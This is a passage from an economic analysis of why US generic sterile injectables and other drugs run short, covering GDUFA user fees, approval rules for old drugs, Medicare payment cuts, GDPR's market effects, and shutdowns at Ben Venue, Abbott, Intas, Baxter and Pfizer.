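The 45% figure covers only cancer drugs, not the anaesthetics, emergency drugs and other injectables that also ran short. It also doesn't mean that each drug gained 45% more makers. A new pair appears when a firm starts making an old generic, but also when a firm launches the first copy of a drug whose patent has expired. An unusual number of these drugs lost their patents from 2008 on. In 2010, three or fewer makers still accounted for at least 90% of the units sold for 28 of the 33 generic cancer injectables in one sample.

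Haninger and colleagues attribute the shortages to limited factory capacity. Between 2006 and 2010, sales volume grew by 52% for generic injectables overall and by nearly 30% for generic cancer injectables, while capacity stayed about the same. Manufacturers could choose from more drugs but had no more capacity to make them, so adding one drug often meant making less of another. Plants running close to their limits also had less time for maintenance and little spare capacity when something went wrong. This matches the theoretical result that extra suppliers reduce the expected loss only if they have spare capacity.

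Price data support the idea that makers dropped the least profitable drugs. Haninger and colleagues compared 44 cancer injectables that ran short after 2008 with 28 that did not. Between early 2006 and early 2008, before the shortages, the average price of the drugs that later ran short fell by 26.5%, and the volume that Medicare paid for fell by 6.9%. For the other drugs, prices hardly moved and volume rose by 11.2%.

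The paper also looked for a wave of mergers and found fewer than a dozen since 2005, most of them small. Manufacturers said that mergers had not closed any plants, and FDA data were consistent with this. But small deals are easy to miss. Berndt and colleagues point out that in 2017 firms had to notify antitrust authorities only of deals worth more than $80.8 million, and many generic markets are worth a tiny fraction of that.

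Several large makers were building or upgrading plants, and Haninger and colleagues expected shortages to become sporadic once the new capacity opened, which they thought was at least 18 months away. Instead, the number of active shortages reached a record in 2014. Limited capacity may well explain why shortages spread so fast in 2010, but it doesn't explain why they lasted.

### The drugs that ran short

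A federal task force led by the FDA took a broader look in 2019, examining 163 drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017. It counted each form of an active ingredient as a separate drug. For 62% of the drugs, the shortage followed a manufacturing or quality problem. Haninger and colleagues had put the share at 54% for sterile injectables, and GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, also found that quality problems were a frequent cause.

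The 163 drugs were mostly old and cheap, and nearly half were both generic and sterile injectables. To compare them with drugs that had not run short, the analysts ranked each one's price in the year before its shortage against those of all other drugs sold in the same form. The injectables typically sold at relatively low prices. The ranking does not show whether, among equally cheap drugs, those with one maker were more likely to run short than those with four.

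The task force named three root causes:

1. Makers have too little incentive to produce less profitable drugs.
2. Buyers do not recognise or reward makers with good quality systems.
3. Logistical and regulatory obstacles slow the market's recovery after a disruption.

Safety regulation appears mainly in the third. To fill a gap, a drug maker may need approval from regulators in several other countries as well as the FDA, or a new source of active ingredient. On this account, rules do more to prolong shortages than to start them. That conclusion is favorable to the FDA, but the task force also included the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs.

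Manufacturers' explanations are much less informative. In 2010 they blamed regulatory issues for 1% of shortages and gave no known reason for 47%, according to University of Utah figures that Haninger and colleagues reprint. For shortages in 2025, AJMC's *Active US Drug Shortages Rise for Third Straight Quarter* (2026) gives 2% for regulatory problems and 59% for unknown or undisclosed causes. Regulation may have contributed to more than 2% of shortages, because a firm that closes a line after a bad inspection could report a manufacturing problem, a business decision or no reason at all.

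### Shortage counts up to 2026

The longest series of data on drug shortages comes from the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP), which works with the University of Utah. It counted 70 new shortages in 2006 and 211 in 2010. The number of active shortages, including those that began in earlier years, reached 320 in 2014 and a record 323 in early 2024, according to AHA's *ASHP reports record high number drug shortages* (2024).

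Since then the count has dropped, to 270 in March 2025 (Healthcare Purchasing News, *ASHP Releases Report on National Drug Shortages for March 2025*, 2025) and 216 at the end of that year. ASHP found only 89 new shortages in 2025, the fewest since 2006 (Becker's Hospital Review, *New drug shortages hit 20-year low*). Active shortages then rose to 227 by the middle of 2026. In October, Jeffries (2026) reported in *Cancer drug shortages worsen* that disruptions at Pfizer and rising demand were making cancer drugs scarcer.

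At the end of 2025, ASHP counted 216 shortages, USP counted 75, and the FDA counted 93, according to the software firm IntuitionLabs's report of the FDA figure. ASHP lists any supply problem that changes how a hospital pharmacy prepares a drug or forces doctors to choose another one. The FDA lists a drug only when all the interchangeable versions together fall short of national demand, so a hospital may struggle to find a drug that the FDA considers adequately supplied.

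Many drugs can also remain in shortage for years even as the total number of shortages falls. Eglovitch (2026), in *USP*, reported that more than 64% of the drugs on the USP list had been in shortage for over three years, and 39% for over five.

Not every listed drug becomes scarce across the country. *Drug Supply Shortages* (Lyons, 2026) describes a study that compared reports of supply disruptions from 2017 to 2021 with purchases. Purchases fell by at least a third within six months after 13.7% of the reports, compared with 4.1% for similar drugs without a report. A rise in the number of listed drugs may therefore reflect more warnings as well as more actual scarcity.

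AJMC reported that 48% of the new shortages in the first half of 2026 involved drugs with a single source, but this is much weaker evidence that having few suppliers makes supply fragile than it may first appear. About 40% of generics had only one maker in the 2004–2016 sales records, so if shortages struck drugs at random, roughly 40% of them would have involved single-maker drugs anyway. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different years and ASHP also lists brand-name drugs. The 48% figure also doesn't measure severity, which matters because losing a sole maker can remove a drug entirely.

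### Association and cause

Drugs with few makers tend to have low profits and frequent shortages, as the contrast between injectables and pills shows. The link is weaker when we look at changes over time. Shortages of sterile injectables rose fivefold between 2006 and 2010, while the average number of makers per injectable hardly changed. Having few makers may have left those drugs vulnerable, but something else must have changed to trigger the surge.

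Market size alone could produce the pattern across drugs, since small markets have few makers and low profits whatever the rules are. Shortages may also reduce the number of makers. In the sales records, a firm counts as having left the market after two quarters without sales, so if a plant stops for repairs and its stock runs out, the drug has one fewer recorded maker six months later. Prices fell before the cancer drug shortages, perhaps because buyers pushed them too low. But prices also fall when new competitors arrive, so some drugs may have run short after gaining makers.

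Comparing the years before and after the fees does not solve this problem. The 2012 law that created the fees also gave the FDA new duties on shortages, and GAO credits the agency's better response with preventing more of them. Wider insurance coverage and a wave of patent expirations also changed the market in the same period.

More fundamentally, none of these datasets records how strictly the FDA inspected a plant or what its owner spent to comply. Even if shortages correlated perfectly with having few suppliers, it would take a natural experiment to show whether safety rules had reduced the number of suppliers.

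## What happened when rules, fees or payments changed

The best-documented change in generic makers' regulatory costs is the introduction of fees under the Generic Drug User Fee Amendments (GDUFA), which Congress passed in 2012. Under GDUFA, makers pay the FDA to review their applications and inspect their plants. The fees work like the fixed part of a compliance cost, though they are not safety rules. The amounts are public, unlike what a firm spends to keep a plant up to standard.

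### The first generic drug fees

Congress was responding to slow reviews of generic drugs and uneven inspections of the plants that made them. In March 2012 the median review of a generic application took about 31 months and over 2,500 applications were waiting, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FDA had to inspect domestic plants every two years but had no schedule for foreign ones. In 2008 it had linked at least 81 deaths to a contaminated Chinese ingredient in heparin, a blood thinner. Officials admitted mistakenly failing to inspect the plant, but said an inspection would not have caught the contamination (Berndt, Conti and Murphy, *The generic drug user fee amendments*, 2018).

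The industry agreed to pay about $300 million a year for five years from October 2012. Yearly fees on plants were meant to supply 70% of this. The rest came from one-time fees on applications and on master files, the confidential documents in which ingredient makers describe their processes to the FDA. A domestic plant making finished drugs paid $175,389 in fiscal 2013 and $258,646 in fiscal 2017. An ingredient plant paid about a sixth as much, and foreign plants of either kind paid $15,000 more than domestic ones.

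The plant fee did not vary with output or sales. Plants owed it as soon as an application named them, which could be years before the FDA approved the drug. A plant that made no generics for a year still owed the fee, although the FDA waived the equivalent fee for brand-name plants in that situation.

Suppose each product has sales of $800,000 a year, about what one maker of a generic typically sold in 2016. At the 2017 rate, a plant with 50 such products pays about $5,200 for each, or 0.6% of sales, while a plant with only one pays 32%.

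The fee is an even greater burden for a back-up plant. Suppose a drug company names a contract manufacturer, a firm that makes drugs for others, as the second source for one product, and the main plant breaks down one year in five. If the back-up plant makes no other generics, its owner still pays the fee every year, which comes to about $1.3 million for each year the plant is needed, more than the product's yearly sales. A back-up plant that already makes other generics pays nothing extra.

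The fee made a stand-alone second source very expensive, while a shared one was free. Berndt and colleagues warn that this encourages drug companies to close plants or avoid owning them, and to send their production to a few contract manufacturers. Four sellers of the same drug can then all depend on one plant.

The fee also discouraged firms from keeping approvals for drugs they no longer sold, since a firm that did so could still owe a plant fee. Giving up the approval ended the fee, but the firm could then no longer return to the market quickly.

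This design favored large firms. *Economic Impacts of the Generic Drug User Fee Act Fee Structure* (Dong and colleagues, 2017) found that the ten companies with the most approvals held nearly half of all generic approvals but paid about 14% of the plant fees. They paid about a sixth as much per approval as other companies. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because many approved drugs are not on sale and large firms also use contractors, who pay the fee themselves.

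Contract manufacturers suspected that this was deliberate. The FDA had negotiated the fees with associations of generic makers and ingredient makers, and firms that only did contract work were not represented. Their association's president, Gil Roth, asked why a plant with one generic client should pay "the same as a Teva facility that pumps out a billion tablets". An industry lawyer found it suspicious that the law copied the brand-name fees but left out their waivers. The fees fit the theory of raising rivals' costs, but nobody produced evidence of intent, and a trade journalist who covered the dispute thought the negotiators might have forgotten that such firms existed.

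### Plant counts after the fees began

The law required plants to register every year, which produced the first public count of the factories that make American generics. The table comes from the registrations that Berndt and colleagues collected.

| Registered plants | 2013 | 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,643 | 1,464 | −11% |
| Domestic | 447 | 356 | −20% |
| Foreign | 1,196 | 1,108 | −7% |
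| Finished drugs | 758 | 675 | −11% |
| Active ingredients | 885 | 789 | −11% |

The other rows make it doubtful that the fees caused the change in the first row. Finished-drug plants paid about six times as much as ingredient plants, yet the two groups shrank at the same rate. If the fee had caused most of the closures, the finished-drug group should have shrunk faster, unless ingredient plants were already much more fragile. Foreign plants paid more than domestic ones and faced more inspections than before, yet the number of domestic plants fell nearly three times as fast. Production had been moving to India, China and eastern Europe for a decade, which probably explains much of the domestic fall.

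The counts are also rough. Registration began with the fees, so there is no earlier figure to compare with. One early check suggested that about one plant in eight had failed to register, and people in the industry said the list included companies they were certain no longer existed. Some of the fall may therefore come from the FDA correcting its records. Some plants may also have dropped a small line of generics to avoid the fee while still making other products, which matters for supply but is not a closure. The total fell by 175 in 2015 but rose by 65 in 2016.

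Mergers may have closed plants too. *Merger mania* reports record numbers of pharmaceutical mergers and acquisitions in 2014 and 2015, in the middle of the period. Exits from generic markets were also already high before the fees began, as the sales records showed.

The FDA had to raise a fixed sum each year and divided it by the number of plants, so every plant that left did raise the fee for the rest, which could push out more of them. The agency attributed the 2017 increase to falling registrations (RAPS's *FDA lowers ANDA fee rates for 2017*). If the number of finished-drug plants had stayed at its 2013 level, the domestic fee in 2017 would have been about $230,000 instead of $258,646. The drop in plants therefore accounts for about a third of the rise since 2013, and a larger revenue target accounts for the rest.

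The fees may have deterred small ingredient makers. The fee for a new master file more than doubled between 2013 and 2017, from $21,340 to $51,140, and the FDA's forecast of new files fell from 700 to 369. Berndt and colleagues think the drop could reflect fewer small contractors entering, but they call the cause unclear. The forecast rose to 516 the next year, although the fee was only slightly lower.

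However, the fees also paid for faster reviews, and delay is itself a compliance cost. The average first round of review fell from 26 months for applications filed in fiscal 2013 to about 14 months for those filed in fiscal 2015, according to GAO figures that the Congressional Research Service cites. Approvals, including tentative ones, fell from 594 per year before the fees to 549 per year in the first three years, then rose to 835 in 2016. A firm that gets to market a year sooner may well make more money even after paying the fee.

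The fees probably pushed out some plants that made very few generics, and probably made stand-alone back-ups rarer. They probably did not cause most of the 11% fall. Even if they had caused all of it, the number of firms selling each drug might not have changed much.

### The 2017 redesign

Industry and the FDA acknowledged several of these problems when they renegotiated the programme, and the new design took effect in October 2017. The programme now raised more money, $493.6 million a year, but only 27% of it came from plants. A plant paid only once the FDA had approved a drug application that named it, and a plant making both ingredients and finished drugs paid one fee. Contract manufacturers of finished drugs paid a third of the normal fee, a share that has since dropped to 24%.

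To replace the lost revenue, the FDA charged companies a new yearly fee based on how many approvals they and their affiliates held. A company with 20 or more paid the full amount, one with six to 19 paid 40%, and one with five or fewer paid 10% (FDA's *Generic Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2018* (2017)). The table applies the rates to four invented American firms. The last column uses rates from RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*.

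| Yearly fees | 2017 | 2018 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract plant with no approvals of its own | $258,646 | $70,362 | $55,208 |
| One approval, no plant | $0 | $159,079 | $192,729 |
| One approval, one plant | $258,646 | $370,166 | $422,762 |
| 50 approvals, two plants | $517,292 | $2,012,966 | $2,387,357 |

The redesign cut the fee for a contract plant by 73%, which helps back-up suppliers most, and roughly quadrupled the large firm's yearly bill. But a small firm that stayed in the market with its own plant paid 43% more than before, even though the reform was meant to address small firms' complaints.

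Entering the market got cheaper for a firm with a new plant. Under the old fee design, a firm that waited two years for approval paid about $517,000 in plant fees at 2017 rates, plus a $70,480 application fee. Under the new design, it paid a $171,823 application fee and nothing more until approval.

The new fee design still favours large companies. Berndt and Conti (2017), in *Challenges in Maintaining Competition in Small Generic Drug Markets*, calculated that Teva, with 1,569 approvals, would pay about $1,014 per approval, while a company with one approval would pay about $160,000. They argued that this encourages mergers, since a buyer that already pays the full fee can add a small firm's approvals without paying any more in fees.

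The fee also jumps at each threshold. At 2027 rates, a company's sixth approval adds $578,187 to its yearly bill, and its twentieth adds $1,156,375. A typical generic might bring in only $800,000 a year, so a company with five approvals has a strong reason to stop there. One with seven, two of them dormant, has a strong reason to give up the dormant ones. FDA expected some companies to do this and allowed for it when it set the first rates.

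Later data give little support to the idea that fees shrank the industry. The plant counts below from 2018 onward are not comparable with the earlier counts, because the FDA switched from registrations to its own records of plants named in approved applications. The 2026 figures come from FDA's *Generic Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), and the 2027 figures come from Lachman Consultants' *GDUFA Fees Announced for FY 2027* (2026).

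| Fee-paying plants | 2018 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 332 | 313 | 329 |
| Foreign | 818 | 1,098 | 1,159 |
| All | 1,150 | 1,411 | 1,488 |
| Contract plants, included above | 168 | 226 | 247 |

The total number of plants rose by 29% in nine years, and all of the growth was abroad. The number of contract plants grew by 47%, compared with about 25% for other finished-drug plants and for ingredient plants. Faster growth in contract plants would be expected after a cut in their fee, although some may belong to companies that sold their drug approvals and kept the factory.

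The number of companies holding approvals moved the other way. The FDA's lists showed 339 companies with five or fewer approvals in 2017 and 259 in 2025, while companies with 20 or more rose from 65 to 88. These lists overstate any consolidation of the kind Berndt and Conti predicted, because the 2017 list included many companies that had merged or closed without reporting it. After adjusting for inactive approvals, unclaimed affiliates and other factors, the FDA expected 258 small companies to pay in 2018 and 221 in 2026, a fall of 14% instead of 24%. The expected number of paying companies of all sizes fell by only 13, from 372 to 359. Some small companies also moved into a larger size category by winning approvals.

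### The fee talks of 2026

Like the old plant fee, the application fee rises when fewer applications are filed, and the higher fee can discourage further applications. It has risen faster than the plant fee did and will be $375,684 in fiscal 2027, more than five times the 2017 level. About two thirds of the rise between 2018 and 2026 came from dividing the revenue among fewer applications. The FDA based the 2018 fee on 948 applications and the 2026 fee on 618, and Lachman Consultants counted 580 over the year to mid-2026.

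The fee could deter applications for a few marginal products but not for most. The FDA received only 539 applications in fiscal 2015, when the fee was $58,730. The fee is now 3 to 6% of the $5.9 million to $12.2 million that Holtkamp and Murphy assumed it costs to bring one generic injectable to market.

The current programme expires at the end of September 2027. This time the contract manufacturers' association is taking part in the talks on its renewal, alongside the generic and ingredient makers (Al-Faruque (2026), in *GDUFA IV*). The FDA has proposed raising the surcharge on foreign plants from $15,000 to $25,000 and waiving fees for three years for companies that start making generics or their ingredients in the United States. Industry warned that the surcharge could lead companies to leave the American market (Eglovitch (2026), in *GDUFA IV*).

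An extra $10,000 would raise the fee for a foreign finished-drug plant by 4%, which is little reason to abandon a product that sells well. It would raise the fee for a foreign ingredient plant by 18%, and some of those plants supply tiny quantities. So the warning is more plausible for obscure ingredients than for the industry as a whole.

The waiver is also small. According to FDA minutes, it covers the first three years in which a new plant would owe the yearly fee. That saves a finished-drug plant about $690,000, while a new sterile plant costs more than $500 million. Other FDA minutes record industry's objection that existing American plants would have to make up the lost revenue. But the waiver loses revenue only on plants that would have been built anyway, since a plant that exists because of the waiver would otherwise have paid nothing.

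### When old drugs had to gain approval

A fee adds to a supplier's costs, while an approval requirement can force a supplier out of the market. Some American medicines were first sold before the law required proof of safety or effectiveness, and companies kept selling them without approval. In 2006 the FDA began its Unapproved Drugs Initiative to end this. It encouraged makers to apply for approval, and once one of them had an approved version, the FDA could order the others to stop selling theirs.

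The notorious case is colchicine, a very old gout remedy. URL Pharma ran a trial, won approval in 2009 with a period of exclusive rights, and raised the price from nine cents to $4.85 a pill (Kesselheim and Solomon, 2010, *Incentives for Drug Development*). The FDA then ordered the unapproved versions off the market.

Gupta, Dhruva, Fox and colleagues (2017), in *The FDA Unapproved Drugs Initiative*, studied all 34 drugs that the initiative affected between 2006 and 2015, comparing the two years before each drug's approval or the FDA's action with the two years after.

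| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that had a shortage | 17 of 34 | 25 of 34 |
| Median time in shortage | 31 days | 217 days |

For the 26 drugs with price data, the median price rise was 37%, and a quarter of them rose by more than 204%.

The price result is fairly convincing, because old drugs rarely jump in price by a third without losing competitors. The shortage result is weaker. Only eight more drugs were in shortage, and the differences in both rows are of borderline statistical significance. The study also has no comparison group, and new shortages across all drugs tripled between 2006 and 2010, so a drug that the FDA acted on in 2008 would have been more likely to run short afterwards anyway.

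Still, this is the clearest support in medicines for the claim that safety rules reduce the number of suppliers, because the rule removed suppliers directly. The mechanism differed from the one in the entry model. Nearly 90% of the drugs that gained approval did so on the basis of published literature or bioequivalence studies, with no new trials, so compliance was often fairly cheap. The number of suppliers fell because the other sellers were ordered to leave, and sometimes the approved seller also received exclusive rights. A regulator that gave every existing seller time to qualify, and granted no exclusivity, might have got the safety benefit with a smaller loss of competition.

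The episode is also the nearest medical parallel to licensing frontier AI models that are already on sale. It suggests that how regulators treat existing products during the transition can matter as much as the standard itself.

### The Medicare payment cut

The strongest rival explanation for shortages is a change in Medicare payments rather than a safety rule. Until the mid-2000s, Medicare paid doctors for the drugs they gave in their clinics based on published list prices, which were often far above what the doctors had paid. Under a 2003 law, Medicare switched in 2005 to paying the average price manufacturers actually charged, plus 6%.

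Suppose a generic had a list price of $100 and a real price of $20. At the old rate of 95% of the list price, the clinic received $95 and kept $75. Under the new rule it received $21.20 and kept $1.20. Small differences in price now mattered much more to the clinic, and every discount a manufacturer gave lowered the average price on which Medicare based later payments. Raising a price also became harder, because Medicare based payments on sales from two quarters earlier, so clinics could lose money on each dose for half a year after an increase.

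Yurukoglu, Liebman and Ridley (2017), in *The Role of Government Reimbursement in Drug Shortages*, tested whether a cut in Medicare payments to doctors contributed to shortages. They hypothesised that lower payments pushed down manufacturers' prices, which gave manufacturers less reason to invest in capacity and reliability or to launch new products. The cut affected some drugs far more than others. For example, prostate cancer drugs go mostly to Medicare patients, while hardly any Medicare patients take childhood leukaemia drugs. After the cut, shortages rose more for drugs with a larger share of Medicare patients. They also rose more where payments to doctors fell further and where manufacturers' prices fell further.

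This design is better than the plant counts or the before-and-after study of old drugs, because a general surge in shortages or tightening of inspections would also have affected drugs with few Medicare patients. Something other than the payment cut could explain the pattern only if it affected drugs with many Medicare patients more, and at the same time. A crackdown on cancer drug plants could have done this, since many cancer patients are older.

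Payments fell in 2005, but the worst of the surge in shortages came around 2010, which slightly weakens the case that the cuts caused it. A lag is plausible, though, if lower payments led owners to stop maintaining or expanding their plants. Haninger and colleagues also found that prices of cancer injectables fell before the drugs ran short, which fits this explanation.

The payment study shows that shortages can spread because of a change in what buyers pay, with no change in the rules. It does not show that safety rules are harmless, since a plant that cannot afford repairs still has to fail some standard before it closes. Blaming compliance costs for a maker's exit therefore requires evidence that the maker would have survived at the lower price without those costs.

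### Europe's data protection law

Drugs differ from software in many ways, so a digital case is also useful. The best studied is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It requires firms to have a legal basis for processing personal data, give people rights over that data, and document what they do with it. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide sales. Much of the compliance work is the same for a firm with a thousand users as for one with a million, and the law applies to foreign companies that serve Europeans.

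*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for technology such as advertising, visitor statistics and embedded video. A week after the GDPR took effect, websites' use of vendors for EU residents had dropped by 15%. The 17% rise in concentration that R Street quotes comes from this study, and the gains went mostly to services owned by Google and Facebook.

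Vendor use and concentration had both returned to about their old levels by the end of 2018. The change persisted only in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely. Buyers' nervous first reactions are apparently a poor guide to a market's long-run structure, except where enforcement remains a real threat.

The effect on mobile apps was much larger. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of available apps to GDPR, and found that new app releases fell by half in the following quarters. Their model implies that consumers lose about a third of the value they get from apps in the long run, before counting any benefit to privacy.

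The store is global and the law reached nearly any app with European users, so the headline estimate depends heavily on timing and could include the effects of other changes to the store in 2018. Many apps also earn almost nothing, and losing an abandoned app harms nobody. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody knows in advance which ones will be useful.

*Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) compared companies that were more and less exposed to European customers, before and after the GDPR took effect in 2018. Exposed companies' profits fell by 8% and their sales by 2%. Small technology companies' profits fell by almost double the average, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. A fixed compliance cost should produce this pattern. However, these results are about profits, and a company whose profits drop by 15% usually stays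 in business.

Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, measured GDPR's cost more directly, using seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. European firms cut their data storage by 26% and their data processing by 15% relative to similar American firms. Firms would be expected to respond this way if the law had made data about 20% more expensive. This cost grows with the amount of data a firm uses, so GDPR seems to have raised marginal costs as well as fixed ones.

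The size of these effects depends less on how strict a rule is than on its cost relative to a supplier's earnings. Huge numbers of apps with almost no earnings exited, a plant with one generic client faced a fee worth a third of its sales, and GDPR barely affected the largest technology companies. None of these studies covers a market in which every supplier already spends billions of dollars to take part.

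## Plant shutdowns and what companies say

A shutdown shows how much rivals can produce, and how soon, when a supplier suddenly disappears. But the well-known cases are not a fair sample, because few people write up a closure that other makers covered within weeks. *FDA Fires Back at Legislative Critics, Blames Manufacturers for Drug Shortages* (Gaffney, 2012) reports that the FDA told Congress it had averted 195 shortages in 2011. More than 250 new ones occurred that year. The five cases below show how losing one plant can cause a national shortage, but not how often it does.

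### Ben Venue and Doxil, 2011 to 2013

Doxil is an injected cancer drug that Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, sold but did not make. Its only source was a plant in Bedford, Ohio, run by Ben Venue Laboratories, a contract manufacturer owned by the German company Boehringer Ingelheim.

Ben Venue stopped most production in November 2011, after FDA inspectors found serious violations. The head of the Janssen unit that sold Doxil blamed "equipment failures" at Ben Venue, the drug's manufacturer, RAPS reported. That understated the plant's problems. Companies had withdrawn its drugs about 40 times since 2002, according to BioSpace's *Boehringer Ingelheim Corporation Ohio Drug Plant Shut by U.S. on Quality Issues*. FDA inspectors also found that neglected equipment was shedding particles into injectable drugs (Pharmaceutical Processing World's *Federal Judge Approves Consent Decree with Ben Venue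 Laboratories* (2013)).

Limited production resumed in October 2012. In January 2013 the company signed a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces. While repairs went on, the decree let the plant keep making more than 100 drugs that patients needed (Pharmaceutical Online's *Ben Venue Laboratories, Inc. Regulatory And Manufacturing Update* (2013)). But in two years of repairs the plant made only 17 of 65 expected batches of Doxil (Lee's *The Drug Shortage Crisis* (2015)). Boehringer had spent about $350 million on repairs when it announced in October 2013 that it would close the plant (Pharmafile's *1,100 jobs to go as Ben Venue confirms closure of Bedford unit* (2013)).

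Janssen rationed its remaining Doxil. In February 2012, about three months after the shutdown, the FDA began allowing imports of Lipodox, an unapproved equivalent made by the Indian company Sun Pharma. The FDA approved Sun's product as a generic a year later, so there was an approved second source 15 months after the shutdown.

The substitute may not have worked as well. The review *The impacts of medication shortages on patient outcomes* describes a study of patients with recurrent ovarian cancer who received Lipodox during the shortage. None of their tumours responded, and nine patients died of the disease. The study was small and recurrent ovarian cancer often resists treatment, so the results raise concern but don't prove that Lipodox was less effective. In two other studies covered by the review, patients with leukaemia or lymphoma who received substitutes for daunorubicin, another scarce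 drug, did about as well as usual.

Years of poor quality caused this shutdown, and a business decision made it permanent. Without enforcement, though, the plant would have kept selling. The $350 million bill works out to $3.5 million for each of 100 drugs, which is a lot when the whole US market for a typical generic is worth less than $10 million a year. But part of that bill was for maintenance that the owner should have paid for earlier.

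### Abbott's infant formula, 2022

Infant formula is a food, but the FDA inspects the plants that make it. Four suppliers have 97% of American sales, according to the nutrition scholar Marion Nestle (2024). Before the formula shortage, Abbott made about 40% of the country's powdered formula, much of it in Sturgis, Michigan.

In September 2021 a former employee told the FDA that the plant had falsified records, released untested formula and hidden information during a 2019 audit. The employee also reported a possible link to infections with *Cronobacter*, a bacterium that can kill newborns. Abbott recalled products and paused production at the plant in February 2022, on the FDA's advice. A storm later flooded the site and shut it again (National Academies, *2022 Infant Formula Shortage and Response*, 2024).

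To fill the gap, the government flew in foreign formula and the FDA chose not to enforce some of its import rules. Rivals also sent more formula to the states that Abbott supplied, but this caused shortages in the states they had contracts to serve. More than half of American formula goes to families in WIC, a federal nutrition programme. Each state's WIC programme buys from a single company, which ends up with an average of 84% of all formula sales in that state, according to FTC findings that the Cato Institute quotes. Rivals earned the full wholesale price in Abbott's states and much less in their own, so they had a reason to divert formula.

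Parents also stockpiled. In a survey of 178 families, a fifth had at least four weeks' supply at home. The emergency waivers of WIC's rules on brands and container sizes ended between February and June 2023, which suggests recovery took a year or more.

Poor quality control shut down the plant, and WIC's purchasing rules made the resulting shortage worse. Safety rules probably did more to slow the recovery than to start the shortage, since foreign formula could not easily enter the US until the FDA relaxed the rules. Some manufacturers told the FTC that the FDA's testing and review requirements make it too expensive to enter the market. The National Academies considered concentration of production a greater weakness than concentration of sales.

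### Intas and cisplatin, 2022 to 2023

Intas, an Indian company, made more than half of the American supply of two cheap chemotherapy drugs, cisplatin and carboplatin, at a plant near Ahmedabad. Doctors use them to treat as many as 500,000 new cancer cases a year. On 22 November 2022, FDA inspectors found hundreds of bags of shredded documents in a garbage truck at the plant (KFF Health News' *Drugmakers Are Abandoning Cheap Generics*). Someone had also poured acid on quality-control records, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accord resumes making cancer drug cisplatin*.

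Intas then stopped production without consulting the FDA. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the agency's drug centre, publicly criticised the company for this (Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Cavazzoni Criticizes Plant Shutdown That Triggered Serious Cisplatin Shortage*). Intas resumed making cisplatin about a year after the inspection.

In the meantime the FDA allowed imports from other foreign makers. In June 2023 it put Intas on a list of firms whose products border officials may hold without examining them. But it let Intas ship cisplatin and carboplatin again if batches passed an independent review, which took 45 days (Pink Sheet's *US FDA Balances Urgent Need For Platinum Chemotherapies* (2023)). The agency accepted drugs from a plant it did not trust because patients had too few alternatives, which is an example of the too-important-to-fail problem.

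USP found that the plant made 94 products and was not the sole supplier of any of them. Cisplatin had other makers, but they could not make enough to prevent a shortage.

Concealed poor quality caused the shutdown. An inspection revealed the problem, but the company chose to stop production. If the regulator had ignored the destroyed test records, hospitals would have had no way to know whether the drugs were safe.

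### Baxter's hospital fluids, 2024

A hurricane, not an inspection, caused the largest recent shutdown. In late September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded Baxter's plant at North Cove, North Carolina. The plant made about 60% of the intravenous fluid that American hospitals use, according to MedTech Dive.

Baxter restarted its busiest line at the end of October. With a second line, the plant could make about half its earlier output of these fluids, according to the American Hospital Association's *Baxter announces updated IV solutions production timeline* (2024). All ten lines were running by 28 January 2025, and output was back to normal in February (Baxter (2025)). Rationing continued until the company had rebuilt its stocks. Imports and extra production by competitors helped but could not fully replace the lost supply (HealthExec's *Baxter's Asheville site now fully operational after damage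 from Helene*).

Baxter recovered in under five months, while Ben Venue never did. The damage was too different for a strict comparison, but Baxter's plant had been running well until the flood, and the company had most of a national market to win back. Baxter's case also supports the claim that relying on few suppliers makes supply fragile, whatever caused the concentration.

### Pfizer's long-acting penicillin, 2025 to 2026

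Pfizer is the only American supplier of Bicillin L-A, a penicillin injection (KEYT). The drug is the only recommended treatment for syphilis in pregnancy, an infection that can pass to the baby. On 10 July 2025 Pfizer recalled lots it had distributed over the previous 18 months and warned that it would soon run out of the drug (Pfizer, *Availability Update for Bicillin® L-A*, 2025). It had found particles in the drug and traced them to stoppers from an outside vendor (Becker's Hospital Review, *Pfizer to ration key syphilis treatment amid supply shortage*).

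Doctors had to request the drug for each patient. In January 2026 Pfizer extended the expected shortage into the fourth quarter of the year (SMFM's *Bicillin L-A Recall* (2025)), at least 14 months after the recall. The company had little spare capacity even before the recall. In 2023 it had stopped shipping children's doses to make more adult doses for pregnant women.

The trigger was a quality failure in a part bought from a supplier, and the company recalled the drug itself. A buyer who had checked Pfizer's own factory would not have found the problem.

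### How one plant's loss becomes a national shortage

If a plant that supplies a share *s* of the market shuts down, the other makers must raise their combined output by a fraction *s*/(1 − *s*) to replace the lost supply. This fraction grows faster than the plant's share.

| Product | Share lost | Increase rivals would have needed | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant formula | under 40% | under 67% | about 12–16 months |
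| Cisplatin | over 50% | over 100% | about 12 months to restart |
| Hospital fluids | 60% | 150% | under 5 months |
| Doxil | 100% | no rival to expand | plant closed; generic approved after 15 months |
| Bicillin L-A | 100% | no rival to expand | at least 14 months |

If Baxter's rivals had been running at 90% of capacity, they could have replaced only about 4 of the missing 60 percentage points of supply by running at full capacity. Haninger and colleagues found that injectable makers had about as little spare capacity around 2010, and GAO found in 2014 that other makers still had little room to respond when one halted production.

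Stocks do not help for long. Lee explains that a maker loses little by producing too few vials of a drug but can lose a lot by producing too many, since drugs expire and hospitals will not buy extra vials even at a discount. Many makers therefore produce just enough for current demand.

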